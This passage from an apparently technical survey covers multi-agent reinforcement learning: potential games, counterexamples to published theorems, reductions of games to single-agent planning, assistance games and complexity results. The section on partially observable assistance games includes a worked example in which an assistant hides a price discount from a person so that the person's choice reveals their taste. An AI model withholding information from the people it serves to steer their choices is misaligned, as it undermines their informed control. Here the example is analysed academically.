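Immediate rewards depend only on the state, so any constant function is a potential for each state's game. But A prefers state 0 and B prefers state 1. In either state, one wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ, as in matching pennies.

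Suppose A's choice in each state is fixed. B can then move the game to state 1 and hold it there. Starting from state 0 with γ = 0.9, A earns 2 and B earns 18. If B's choices are fixed instead, A can keep the game in state 0, which is worth 20 to A. So no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium, and the game cannot be a Markov potential game. It does not have an ordinal potential either, because agents who took turns improving their policies would never stop. In equilibrium both agents choose by flipping fair coins, and from state 0 A earns 11 on average and B earns 9.

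The rewards always add up to 2, so subtracting 1 from each agent's reward in every state makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives. Yang and Wang's diagram shows potential games and zero-sum games as separate regions, but this game belongs to both if the potential is defined state by state. Their claim that single-agent learning is safe in potential games would then apply to a version of matching pennies.

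### A shared goal without an exact potential

In the second example, the agents' interests mostly align. They start in a state where they play the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but disagree on how. If both choose action 0, they stay in that state and play again. After any other outcome, they move permanently to a state where they have no choices.

The following payoffs are one way to fill in the example. If both choose 0, A receives 2 and B receives 1. If both choose 1, A receives 1 and B receives 2. Every other outcome pays nothing, and so does the final state. With γ = 0.9, permanent agreement on 0 is worth 20 to A and 10 to B. Starting from both choosing 0, the switcher's payoff changes as follows:

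| Step | Immediate reward | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| A switches to 1 | −2 | −20 |
| B switches to 1 | +2 | +2 |
| A switches back to 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B switches back to 0 | +1 | +10 |
| Sum | 0 | −9 |

The immediate rewards have an exact potential but the values do not. Let p and q be the probabilities with which A and B choose 0. Leonardos and colleagues show that agent i's value from the first state is

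Vᵢ = (φ + uᵢ) / (1 − γpq)

where φ is the one-round potential at those probabilities and uᵢ depends only on the other agent. In a single round, agent i has no influence over uᵢ. Over many rounds, its own policy affects how long the game stays in the first state, and so how many times it collects uᵢ.

An ordinal potential still exists, namely the function (p − 0.517)(q − 0.274). A gains by raising p exactly when q is above about 0.274, and B gains by raising q exactly when p is above about 0.517. Leonardos and colleagues report that φ is also an ordinal potential in their example, but it does not quite work with the payoffs above. When B chooses 0 with probability 0.3, A's better choice is 1 for a single round but 0 in the long run.

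### A zero-sum state in a Markov potential game

The third example is a Markov potential game that contains a zero-sum state. Two agents play a constant-sum game, such as matching pennies, and then pass through a state where each receives what the other received in that game, divided by γ. With γ = 0.9, the winner of matching pennies gains 1 and loses 1/0.9, or about 1.11, one step later. After discounting, the loss exactly cancels the gain. The agents then play an ordinary potential game. After each round of this game, they return to the constant-sum game with a probability that neither controls.

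The matching-pennies state has no potential of its own, so this is not a per-state potential game. But each visit to that state and the next gives both agents the same discounted total, and the values have a potential. So neither class contains the other, whether we start from per-state potential games or from games whose values have a potential.

In a constant-sum game, the agents' payoffs add up to the same total whatever they do, so once this example's transfer is included, neither agent's return depends on its own action. The transfer in the next state offsets the gains and losses that put the agents in conflict. The example shows that a zero-sum state does not rule out a value potential, but it does not show that potentials are common in games with real conflict.

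### When immediate rewards are enough

Leonardos and colleagues give two conditions, C1 and C2, under which a per-state potential game is also a Markov potential game.

C1 requires that transitions not depend on the agents' actions, so P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s). Two shops setting prices would satisfy it if demand rose and fell regardless of those prices. Under C1, an agent's policy changes what happens in each state but not how often the game visits that state. The sum of the one-round potentials, weighted by each state's expected discounted visits, is therefore a potential for the values.

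C2 allows any transitions but restricts the nonstrategic terms. Write each reward as

Rⁱ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + uⁱ(s, a₋ᵢ)

where uⁱ is agent i's nonstrategic term. C2 requires agent i's policy to have no effect on the expected discounted sum of uⁱ. Leonardos and colleagues express this through a gradient. Whenever agent i shifts probability from one action to another, in any state, the sum must stay the same.

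Both conditions are restrictive. Under C1, no action has consequences beyond the current step, which removes the main difficulty of sequential decisions. Mguni, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games with Potentials*, object that it "removes all planning aspects". C2 is nearly the same as the conclusion it is used to prove. An agent's value is the discounted sum of φ plus the discounted sum of uⁱ, so requiring that the agent's policy not affect the second sum is the same as requiring the first to be a potential. C2 is easy to verify when uⁱ is constant, which makes the game a team game apart from a fixed bonus for each agent. Otherwise, verifying it means working out long-run consequences. Leonardos and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions exclude very simple cooperative games, including their second example.

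### State transitivity and the steering game

Mguni and colleagues argue that a weaker condition is enough. They start from a per-state potential game, which they call a stochastic potential game, and add a condition called state transitivity:

Rⁱ(s, a) − Rⁱ(s′, a) = φ(s, a) − φ(s′, a)

for every agent, every joint action a and every pair of states. Moving from one state to another while the actions stay the same must change every agent's reward by the same amount. This rules out the fight over states in Leonardos and colleagues' first example, where moving from state 0 to state 1 costs A 2 points and gains B 2.

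Together, the two conditions imply that Rⁱ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + Fᵢ(a₋ᵢ), where Fᵢ does not depend on the state. Mguni and colleagues conclude that one can find an equilibrium by solving a "dual" MDP, in which a single planner chooses everyone's actions, the states and transitions stay the same, and the reward is φ. Any optimal joint policy in this MDP should be an equilibrium of the original game. If this were true, a game between self-interested agents could be solved as a single-agent problem.

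The result fails in the following small game, which does not come from either paper. Two agents choose actions a₁ and a₂, each either 0 or 1, and the next state is a₁. Agent 1 receives a₂ and agent 2 receives −a₁, so each agent's reward depends only on the other's action.

Neither agent can change its own immediate reward, so φ = 0 is a per-state potential. Rewards do not depend on the state, so state transitivity also holds. Now let the game start in state 0, and compare two policies for each agent. Agent 1 either always chooses 0 or always chooses 1. Agent 2 either always chooses 0 or copies the current state. With γ = 0.9, the switcher's value changes as follows, starting from both agents always choosing 0:

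| Step | Switcher's value before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 switches to always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 switches to copying the state | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 switches back to always 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| Agent 2 switches back to always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | −9 |

Agent 1's value is 9 because agent 2 copies state 1 at every step after the first. For a general discount factor γ, the changes in the switching agent's value add up to −γ/(1 − γ) over the four switches, so the values have no exact potential unless γ = 0. When γ > 0, they have no weighted or ordinal potential either. Three of the switches leave the switching agent's value unchanged, so they must leave the potential unchanged, and the other must lower it. But the four switches return both agents to their starting policies, where the potential must be the same as before.

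The dual MDP gives wrong answers here. Its reward is always 0, so every joint policy is optimal in it. In one such policy, agent 1 always chooses 0 and agent 2 copies the state. Agent 1 could gain 9 by switching to always choosing 1, so this policy is not an equilibrium of the game. The game has deterministic equilibria, such as both agents always choosing 0, but solving the dual MDP does not distinguish them from the other policies.

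In their proof, Mguni and colleagues work backwards from the end of a finite game and split each agent's value into a discounted sum of φ and a discounted sum of Fᵢ(a₋ᵢ). They mistakenly treat the second sum as independent of the state because the function Fᵢ is, but the other agents' actions, which are the input to Fᵢ, can depend on the state. When agent 2 copies the state, agent 1 can raise the second sum by steering towards state 1.

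None of the assumptions in the paper's appendix excludes this game. They require bounded, smooth rewards and policies that vary smoothly with their parameters. The appendix describes another, A.1, as extending potentiality to the state, which matches state transitivity. The paper deals with continuous states and actions, but the example still works if each agent chooses any number between 0 and 1.

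The steering game also helps clarify C2. Leonardos and colleagues introduce C2 as "equality of individual dummy terms", meaning that each agent's nonstrategic term is the same in every state. The steering game meets that description but fails the gradient condition, so the result requires the gradient condition. Mguni and colleagues argue that C2 is a special case of their own class, but they are referring to the verbal description, which is equivalent to state transitivity when combined with a per-state potential. To go further, they divide the rewards in each state by a factor specific to that state. A positive factor preserves the incentives within the state but changes how much that state matters compared with others, which affects the incentives of agents who can influence transitions.

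The theorem's failure does not invalidate the paper's experiments. Mguni and colleagues' algorithm, SPot-AC, estimates φ from observed rewards and then trains the agents as a team to maximise it. They tested it on Braess's paradox, a traffic problem in which an extra road can slow everyone down. An agent could gain about 0.008 on average by deviating from the policies SPot-AC learned, compared with about 0.012 for independent Q-learning and 0.139 for COMIX, which trains on the collective reward. SPot-AC therefore came close to an equilibrium in that network, but it is not guaranteed to do so in every game that satisfies the two conditions.

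### Agents with separate states

One way to avoid the problem is to stop agents from reacting to anything another agent can influence. Suppose the state has a separate component for each agent, such as a robot's position, and each agent's actions affect only its own component. Rewards may still depend on everyone's states and actions. The corridor doesn't meet this condition, because whether East gets across depends on whether West goes at the same time.

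Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) study this setting in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*. They assume a potential φ that changes by the same amount as agent i's reward when agent i changes its action, its own state component or both. The difference between the reward and φ then depends only on the other agents' components and actions. If the other agents respond only to their own components, agent i cannot influence this difference, now or later. The expected sum of φ over the game is therefore a potential for the agents' values.

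The restriction on policies is necessary. Jordan and Kamgarpour state the implication for policies that can depend on the whole state, and the steering game is a counterexample to that version. In this game, agent 1's component is its own last action, agent 2 has no component that changes, and φ = 0 satisfies the assumption. If agent 2 can see agent 1's component, it can copy agent 1's last action. In the learning problem the paper later solves, each agent receives only observations of its own component, so agent 2 cannot do this. Mguni and colleagues criticise an earlier construction by Macua and colleagues (2018) because its policies depend on disjoint parts of the state, which excludes many strategic interactions. The steering game suggests that a potential can exist only if some of these interactions are excluded.

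Jordan and Kamgarpour also let each agent's view of its own component be noisy. An agent may then need its entire history to choose well, so they approximate the problem with a game whose states are the agents' last m observations and actions. This approximate game has only a near-potential. Its equilibria are approximate equilibria of the original game if old information loses relevance quickly enough. Specifically, the gap between any two beliefs about the state must shrink by at least a fixed proportion when both are updated on the same action and observation.

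The paper also describes Dec-POMDPs as a subclass of partially observable Markov potential games, much as team games are a subclass of Markov potential games when every agent sees the state.

### Measuring the distance from a potential

Since exact value potentials are rare and hard to verify, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, measure how far a game is from having one. Take any candidate function Ψ of the starting state and the joint policy. For every change of policy by one agent, compare the change in that agent's value with the change in Ψ, and record the largest mismatch. The number α is the smallest value that this largest mismatch can take over a broad class of bounded, continuous candidates:

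α = min over Ψ of max |ΔVᵢ − ΔΨ|

A Markov potential game has α = 0. Every game with finitely many states and actions has some finite α, since even a constant Ψ gives a finite mismatch. Unlike "team game", the term "Markov α-potential game" therefore excludes no such game if α can be any finite number. The size of α shows how far a game is from being a Markov potential game, in the same units as the agents' values.

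If a joint policy maximises a function that achieves this α, no agent can gain more than α by deviating, because a larger gain would raise the function above its maximum. In the steering game with γ = 0.9, the mismatches over the cycle's four switches total 9, so at least one is 2.25 or more, and α must be at least 2.25. Agent 1 can earn at most 1 per step, or 10 in total when discounted, so an equilibrium guarantee no tighter than 2.25 is fairly weak.

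Guo and colleagues bound α for two kinds of game, one of which is a team game where each agent's reward differs from the team's by at most κ. Their bound for this game is 2κ/(1 − γ)², which equals 20 when κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. This is uninformative if rewards lie between −1 and 1, because no agent's value can then change by more than 20. Using the team's long-run value as Ψ gives a tighter bound. The mismatch then comes entirely from the differences in reward, which add up to at most κ/(1 − γ) under each policy, so α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ), or 2 in the same case. Guo and colleagues' numerical estimates also grow much more slowly with γ than their formula does.

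The other kind is a congestion game, in which N agents share resources such as roads, and the next state depends on how heavily they use each one. The bound on α grows with the number of states, the number of resources and the sensitivity of transitions to usage. It falls as N increases, but Guo and colleagues also scale each agent's payoff by 1/N, so the amount an agent can earn falls too. A small α in a large population therefore does not necessarily mean that agents have little, relative to their payoffs, to gain by deviating.

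Guo and colleagues formulate a linear program that gives an upper bound on α for a particular game. The program has infinitely many constraints, one for every possible change of policy, including randomised ones, whereas the corresponding problem for a one-round game has finitely many.

Static congestion games, which can model traffic, are potential games. But Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Markov Population Potential Game*, consider the usual conditions for a value potential too restrictive for transport systems, and they point out that α can be arbitrarily large. C1 fails when a ride-hailing driver chooses where to look for passengers, because other drivers' choices affect both the expected fare and where the driver is likely to end up next.

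Liu and colleagues instead treat the drivers as a very large population of identical agents, in which no individual has a noticeable effect. They derive one condition on rewards and another on transitions that together guarantee a potential. They judge that transport problems often satisfy the reward condition but generally not the transition condition. If only the reward condition holds, solving the same optimisation problem gives only an approximate equilibrium, in which any two actions that drivers use differ in long-run value by at most ε. They provide bounds on ε that an analyst can calculate before or after solving the problem.

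## Proofs that a many-agent problem is a single-agent problem in disguise

A reduction rewrites a game as a single-agent problem whose solution also solves the game. Researchers have found reductions for team games, Markov potential games, Dec-POMDPs and assistance games, in which a robot helps a person whose goals it does not know. Each reduction lets a planner who decides for everyone use single-agent methods, but agents who learn separately may not find the planner's solution.

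### Treating a joint action as one action

A team game becomes an MDP if one planner chooses every agent's action. The states, transitions, shared reward and discount factor stay the same, and each action of the MDP is a joint action (a¹, …, aᴺ). Craig Boutilier set out this model, the multiagent Markov decision process, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996).

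The optimal value of this MDP equals the highest value of any joint policy in the team game, and some deterministic policy achieves it. A deterministic joint policy splits into one policy per agent, so agents that all observe the state can carry it out without communicating.

The drawback is the number of actions, since ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions. The planner can avoid listing them all if the agents interact only locally. Suppose ten robots stand in a line and the team's reward in a state is a sum of terms, one for each pair of neighbours, so that nine tables of 25 numbers describe it. To maximise the reward, the planner finds the first robot's best reply to each of the second robot's five actions, removes the first robot from the problem, and repeats this down the line. This takes a few hundred comparisons.

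Long-run values don't always split up as neatly as rewards, so *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) approximates the values with a weighted sum of functions that each depend on a small part of the problem.

The reduction also doesn't ensure that agents coordinate when several joint policies are optimal. In the corridor, suppose both parcels are urgent and both robots can read both labels. The team then scores 38 points whichever robot goes first. If each robot solves the MDP separately, East may pick the plan in which East goes first while West picks the plan in which West does. Both have solved the MDP correctly, but they jam at every step and score −100. If they instead flip fair coins at every step until one gets through, they average 30.

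Boutilier considers two remedies. A designer can impose a convention, such as letting the lower-numbered robot go first, or the agents can learn to coordinate separately in each state. Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* adds that coordination problems make it hard to say what a situation is worth. The corridor is worth 38 to robots with a convention but only 30 to robots that flip coins. If another route were worth 35, the coin-flipping robots should take it, even though the corridor is optimal in the joint-action MDP. Boutilier solves this by adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the MDP's state. For robots that repeat whichever order worked first, this means recording whether they have settled on an order.

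### Solving a potential game as one control problem

The agents in a Markov potential game can have different rewards, but a planner can still find an equilibrium by maximising one function. Valcarcel Macua, Zazo and Zazo (2018), in *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games*, describe each agent k's policy by a list of parameters wₖ, such as the weights of a neural network. In the simplest case that they cover, agent k's reward in state x has the form

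rₖ(x, w) = J(x, w) + Θₖ(w₋ₖ)

where J is the same for everyone and Θₖ depends only on the other agents' parameters. The discounted sum of Θₖ is Θₖ/(1 − γ), which agent k cannot change. The discounted sum of J is therefore a potential for the agents' values, and a planner who maximises it over all the parameters finds an equilibrium.

The paper's proof compares the optimality conditions of each agent's problem with those of the planner's problem. It assumes smooth rewards and transitions and convex sets of states and parameters. The result also covers games in which each agent's policy and reward depend on a separate part of the state. The dual MDP of Mguni and colleagues has the same form, but it fails in the steering game because an agent can influence its nonstrategic term through the state.

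Valcarcel Macua and colleagues illustrate the method with a standard model of overfishing. N countries share a stock of fish, x. Each year country k catches a fraction wₖ of the stock and receives the logarithm of its catch. If y fish remain, the stock grows to y^α by the next year, where α is between 0 and 1. Country k's reward is log x + log wₖ, and the potential is

J = log x + log w₁ + … + log w_N

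Maximising the discounted sum of J gives an equilibrium in which each country catches a fraction (1 − αγ)/(αγ + N(1 − αγ)) of the stock each year. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, ten countries together take 92%. A planner maximising their combined reward would take 1 − αγ, or 55%. In units where the stock would settle at 1 without fishing, the equilibrium leads to a stock of about 0.08 and a total yearly catch of about 0.07, while the planner's policy leads to a stock of 0.45 and a catch of about 0.25. The solution to the control problem is an equilibrium, but it is bad for every country because log x appears only once in the potential, although all ten benefit from a larger stock. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues point out that the game may have other equilibria that do not maximise J.

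Their experiment involves four radio users who share a channel. Each user chooses how much power to transmit with, and wants a high data rate and a full battery. If Sₖ is the strength of user k's signal, its data rate is

log(1 + Sₖ/(1 + Σⱼ≠ₖ Sⱼ)) = log(1 + Σⱼ Sⱼ) − log(1 + Σⱼ≠ₖ Sⱼ)

The first term on the right is the same for all users, and user k cannot affect the second, because the other users respond only to their own batteries. TRPO, a standard single-agent algorithm, learned policies that scored 32.34 on the potential. The benchmark, computed with full knowledge of the system, scored 33.19, and the estimated upper bound was 34.90. If that estimate is right, no user could gain more than about 2.6 by deviating, because a user's gain equals the change in the potential. But TRPO received J as its reward, and writing J down requires knowing all the users' reward functions. The experiment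 did not test four learners that each received only their own reward.

### A coordinator who hands out rules

In a Dec-POMDP, a planner cannot simply name an action for each agent, because the best action may depend on something that only that agent has seen. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, solve this by having the planner choose rules instead of actions:

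1. Divide the agents' information into what they all know and what each knows privately.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. At each step, the coordinator gives each agent a rule, or "prescription", that assigns an action to every possible piece of private information. The agent looks up its private information and takes the action.
3. Treat the coordinator's problem as a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the state of the world and everyone's private information, an action is a set of rules, and an observation is whatever becomes common knowledge next.
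4. Translate the solution back. Every joint policy of the original problem corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and the reverse is also true.

Each agent knows the common information, so if all the agents use the same coordinator strategy, each can work out the current rules itself, and nobody has to act as the coordinator while they run. The method also requires a known model, a fixed protocol for sharing information, and agents that never forget the common information.

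The one-round corridor team with private labels is a small example. Each robot has one private bit, urgent or ordinary, and two actions. This allows 2² = 4 rules per robot and 16 pairs of rules. The table gives the team's average score for each pair:

| East's rule | West: always go | West: always wait | West: go if urgent | West: go if ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go | −10 | 28.5 | 7 | 11.5 |
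| Always wait | 28.5 | 0 | 16.75 | 11.75 |
| Go if urgent | 7 | 16.75 | 12 | 11.75 |
| Go if ordinary | 11.5 | 11.75 | 11.75 | 11.5 |

The two pairs worth 28.5 are the fixed orders of crossing. The coordinator chooses one of them, but the robots still need to know which one.

Common information reduces the search for a joint strategy. Nayyar and colleagues consider two controllers that each see one public bit and one private bit. Each controller has 2⁴ = 16 complete strategies, so a direct search must check 256 pairs. A coordinator who sees the public bit can solve the problem separately for each value of that bit, which takes 16 + 16 = 32 checks.

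Private history has the opposite effect. Suppose each robot receives a new private bit at every step and shares nothing. After t bits it could have any of 2ᵗ histories, and a rule must assign an action to each of them:

| Private bits received | Histories per robot | Rules per robot | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |
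| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

These are the coordinator's options at a single step. But if every bit becomes common knowledge one step after it arrives, a rule needs to cover only the latest bit, and the coordinator has 16 options at each step however long the task lasts. The amount of computation the reduction adds depends on how much information stays private. Some added computation is probably unavoidable, because Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, which makes an exact reduction that takes little computation very unlikely.

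The coordinator finds the best policy that the agents' separate information allows, which can be much worse than the best policy with pooled information. Garrido-Merchán calculates the difference for the two rescuers with unreliable private signals. They score 10 if both choose the correct door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. A planner who saw both signals would average 6. If the rescuers lose 2 points for choosing different doors, their best policy is for each to follow its own signal, which averages 5.36. If they lose 20 points, their best policy is to ignore their signals and always choose a door agreed in advance, which averages 0.

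### Methods that plan with public beliefs

The coordinator's probability distribution over the hidden state is a public belief, because every agent can calculate it. Garrido-Merchán identifies the same construction in several learning systems. The Bayesian action decoder, designed for teams, uses a neural network to map the public belief to rules for the agents. ReBeL and Student of Games, which play games such as poker, apply the idea to two players with opposed interests.

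In the zero-sum version, each player has its own coordinator, and the two coordinators play a game without hidden information. A position in this game consists of the public history and a probability distribution over each player's private information. In Kuhn poker, a simplified game with a jack, a queen and a king, suppose the first player always checks with a jack or queen and checks two-thirds of the time with a king. After a check, the public belief about the first player's card is 0.375 for the jack, 0.375 for the queen and 0.25 for the king. A program can search ahead from this position much as a chess program does from a board position.

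These probabilities depend on both the check and the first player's strategy, so the reduction assumes that the players' strategies are common knowledge. If the first player actually checked with every king, all three cards would be equally likely.

The number of possible rules remains the main obstacle in team games. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, 2020) uses neural networks to make the approach practical for larger games. The resulting algorithm, CAPI, computes the whole team's policies together. It found an optimal joint policy most of the time in two games with up to tens of thousands of states and hundreds of actions.

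### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model of a robot that has to learn what a person wants. The model, now usually called an assistance game, has two players who receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes the human's goals. Both players see the state and each other's actions and know the prior distribution of θ, but only the human sees θ.

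The shared reward makes this a Dec-POMDP. It is also a Dec-MDP, since the human sees the full state, but it is not a team game in the sense used here, because the robot does not see θ.

The coordinator's problem is much easier than in a general Dec-POMDP, because the goal θ is the only private information and never changes. The coordinator can choose the robot's action directly and give the human a rule that assigns an action to each θ. The resulting POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where S is the set of world states and Θ is the set of possible goals. At least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

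With three actions and ten possible goals, the human has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules at every step. This number does not depend on how long the game has lasted, but it grows exponentially with the number of goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the human's full information to remove an exponential factor from the computation without losing optimality. The method also drops the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

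Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with an example how a shared reward encourages teaching. A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ = 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, those items are worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes people simply act on their preferences would misread some of these choices. Teaching adds little on average in this game, about 0.27 points on a total of 69.

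The researchers also ran simulations in which a robot learned about rewards on a grid by watching a simulated human move around the grid. The robot made better choices afterwards when the human's route was designed to teach than when the human went straight for the highest reward.

Computing the best pair of policies does not settle what a real robot should do. The paperclip game has another equilibrium with an inverted code, in which the human makes staples to ask for paperclips and paperclips to ask for staples. The human loses at most 2 points by using this code, and neither player gains by abandoning it alone. But if θ = 1 and a human using this code meets a robot that expects the usual one, the human makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and all of them are worthless. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the general difficulty that how the robot should update its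 belief depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done with other goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction assumes someone can program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality".

### When the human cannot see everything either

The human in the original model sees the whole state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops this assumption, so either player may have private observations. The coordinator's rules must then cover the players' private observation histories as well as θ, and the number of possible rules can grow with time, as it does in other Dec-POMDPs.

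The robot's actions can now affect what the human learns. The paper calls an action observation-interfering if another available action would give the human a more informative signal about the state. It also considers games in which one player has no private information and games in which the players can communicate directly.

A small example shows how interference can raise a shared reward. A person buys one piece of fruit today, and an assistant buys ten more tomorrow. The person is equally likely to prefer apples or pears, and gets 1 point for each piece of the preferred fruit. One of the two fruits, picked at random, has a discount worth 3 points today.

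A person who sees the discount and thinks only about today buys the discounted fruit. The assistant learns nothing about the person's taste and has to guess tomorrow, so the total averages 8.5. If the assistant hides the discount, the person buys the preferred fruit, the assistant buys ten more, and the total averages 12.5. Hiding the discount helps only because the person ignores what the assistant could learn. If the person saw the discount and bought the preferred fruit anyway, the total would also average 12.5. If the person could tell the assistant which fruit to buy, the discount could stay visible and the total would average 13.5.

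### What a planner can solve and separate learners can miss

Yang and Wang's claim that single-agent algorithms are safe for agents with a shared objective is true of one algorithm that controls a whole team game. Q-learning over joint actions, for example, converges to the optimal values under the usual conditions. The claim does not carry over to one algorithm per agent, even if there is a unique optimum and so no tie to break. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents share these payoffs:

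| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A planner compares the nine joint actions and chooses A for both agents, which earns 10. For an agent learning alone while its partner explores at random, A earns −3.3 on average, B earns −4.7 and C earns 1.3. If both agents act on these averages, they choose C and earn 4. Neither agent can then earn more by changing only its own action.

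In alternating maximisation, each agent in turn finds its best policy while the others keep theirs fixed. Every step is a single-agent problem, but the agents can still settle on a poor joint policy. If two agents both play C, neither switches, because C is the best reply to C. Sokota notes that the procedure always reaches a local optimum, but that this optimum can be arbitrarily far from the global one.

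The coordinator reduction has a further limitation for learners because updating the public belief requires the transition and observation probabilities, which a planner is given but a learner usually is not.

Separate learners can still have guarantees if their algorithms are designed to work together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated assistance game in which the human sees a hidden state and the assistant sees only the human's actions. It gives a separate polynomial-time algorithm for each player. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward from the best fixed joint policy in hindsight, where both players' actions can depend on the hidden state. The shortfall from that 63% level shrinks roughly as the inverse fourth root of the number of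 rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

The assistant can use any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average reward approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The guarantee still depends on the human following the algorithm designed for the human's role. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing a fraction above 1 − 1/e is computationally intractable.

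## How hard each class is in the worst case

Rewriting a game as a single-agent problem only helps if the new problem is solvable in a reasonable time. Complexity theory describes how the time needed grows with the size of a problem in the hardest cases. Its limits also apply to learning, because anyone with a full description of a game can simulate agents learning in it. If an efficient learning rule always led to an equilibrium quickly, the simulation would be a fast way to compute one. So no such rule exists for a class of games that has no fast way to compute an equilibrium.

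How hard a class is depends on the exact problem being solved. When agents share a reward, the usual problem is to find the best joint policy or, in yes-or-no form, to decide whether any joint policy earns at least K points in T steps. When rewards differ, the usual problem is to find any equilibrium, even one with low rewards.

### The complexity classes

Four classes cover yes-or-no problems:

- P: an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.
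- NP: an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.
- PSPACE: an algorithm can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP: an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long.

Three more cover searches in which a solution always exists:

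- PPAD: a solution exists because a path that starts somewhere must also end somewhere. Finding a Nash equilibrium is the best-known example.
- PLS: the task is to find a local optimum, a solution that no single small change improves.
- CLS: the task is to find a local optimum of a smooth function. This class is exactly the overlap of PPAD and PLS.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. P is provably smaller than NEXP, but nobody has proved that it is smaller than NP or PSPACE. OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems in October 2026, but Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that none of them brings us closer to settling whether P equals NP.

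### The best joint policy

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon MDPs are P-complete and finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one. All three results assume the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Since P is smaller than NEXP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve Dec-POMDPs, and exact algorithms most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

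A policy for a POMDP can also be exponentially long, because it assigns an action to every observation history. But a single agent can work out its best action after one history without deciding what it would do after the others, so a planner can explore the histories one at a time and reuse the same memory. In a Dec-POMDP, East's best action depends on what West does after every history West might have seen, so the planner can't treat the histories separately.

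The proof of hardness uses a tiling problem. The input is a set of tile types, lists of which types may sit side by side and which may sit one above the other, and a number n. The problem is to decide whether tiles can fill an n × n grid under these rules, with a specified type in the top left corner. The input gives n in binary, so a few digits can describe an enormous grid, and the problem is NEXP-complete.

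Bernstein and colleagues turn any tiling problem into a Dec-POMDP with two agents:

1. The environment picks two grid positions at random, one bit at a time. Each agent sees the bits of only one position.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its position.
3. The team loses 1 point if the answers break a rule. Agents at the same position must name the same tile, agents at neighbouring positions must name compatible tiles, and the corner must have its specified tile. Otherwise the team scores 0.

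The team can guarantee a score of 0 if and only if a legal tiling exists. An agent doesn't know its partner's position, so it needs one fixed answer for each position, and those answers amount to a complete tiling. The environment compares the bits of the two positions as they arrive and records only whether the positions match, whether they are neighbours and whether the first is the corner. With n = 1,024, the task lasts about 40 steps, but each agent's policy covers more than a million positions.

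Even a 2 × 2 grid shows the effect of separating the agents. Suppose the tiles are black or white, the top left square must be black, and in any two neighbouring squares the left or upper one must be black and the other white. No legal tiling exists, because the top right square would have to be white because of the square on its left and black because of the square below it. A single agent that saw both positions could still always score 0 by answering "black, white" for every neighbouring pair. Two separate agents break a rule for at least 2 of the 16 possible pairs of positions, so their best average score is −1/8.

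In this construction, neither agent observes whether the two positions are neighbours, so the problem is not a Dec-MDP. Bernstein and colleagues made it one by adding a third agent that observes the whole state but cannot act. This proved that Dec-MDPs with three or more agents are NEXP-complete, but the two-agent case was still open in 2000. The 2002 journal version proved that two-agent Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete too. The worst-case complexity is therefore the same whether or not the agents could identify the state by pooling their observations.

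Approximating the optimum of a Dec-MDP is as hard as finding it exactly, according to a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues cited in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004).

### Agents that barely affect one another

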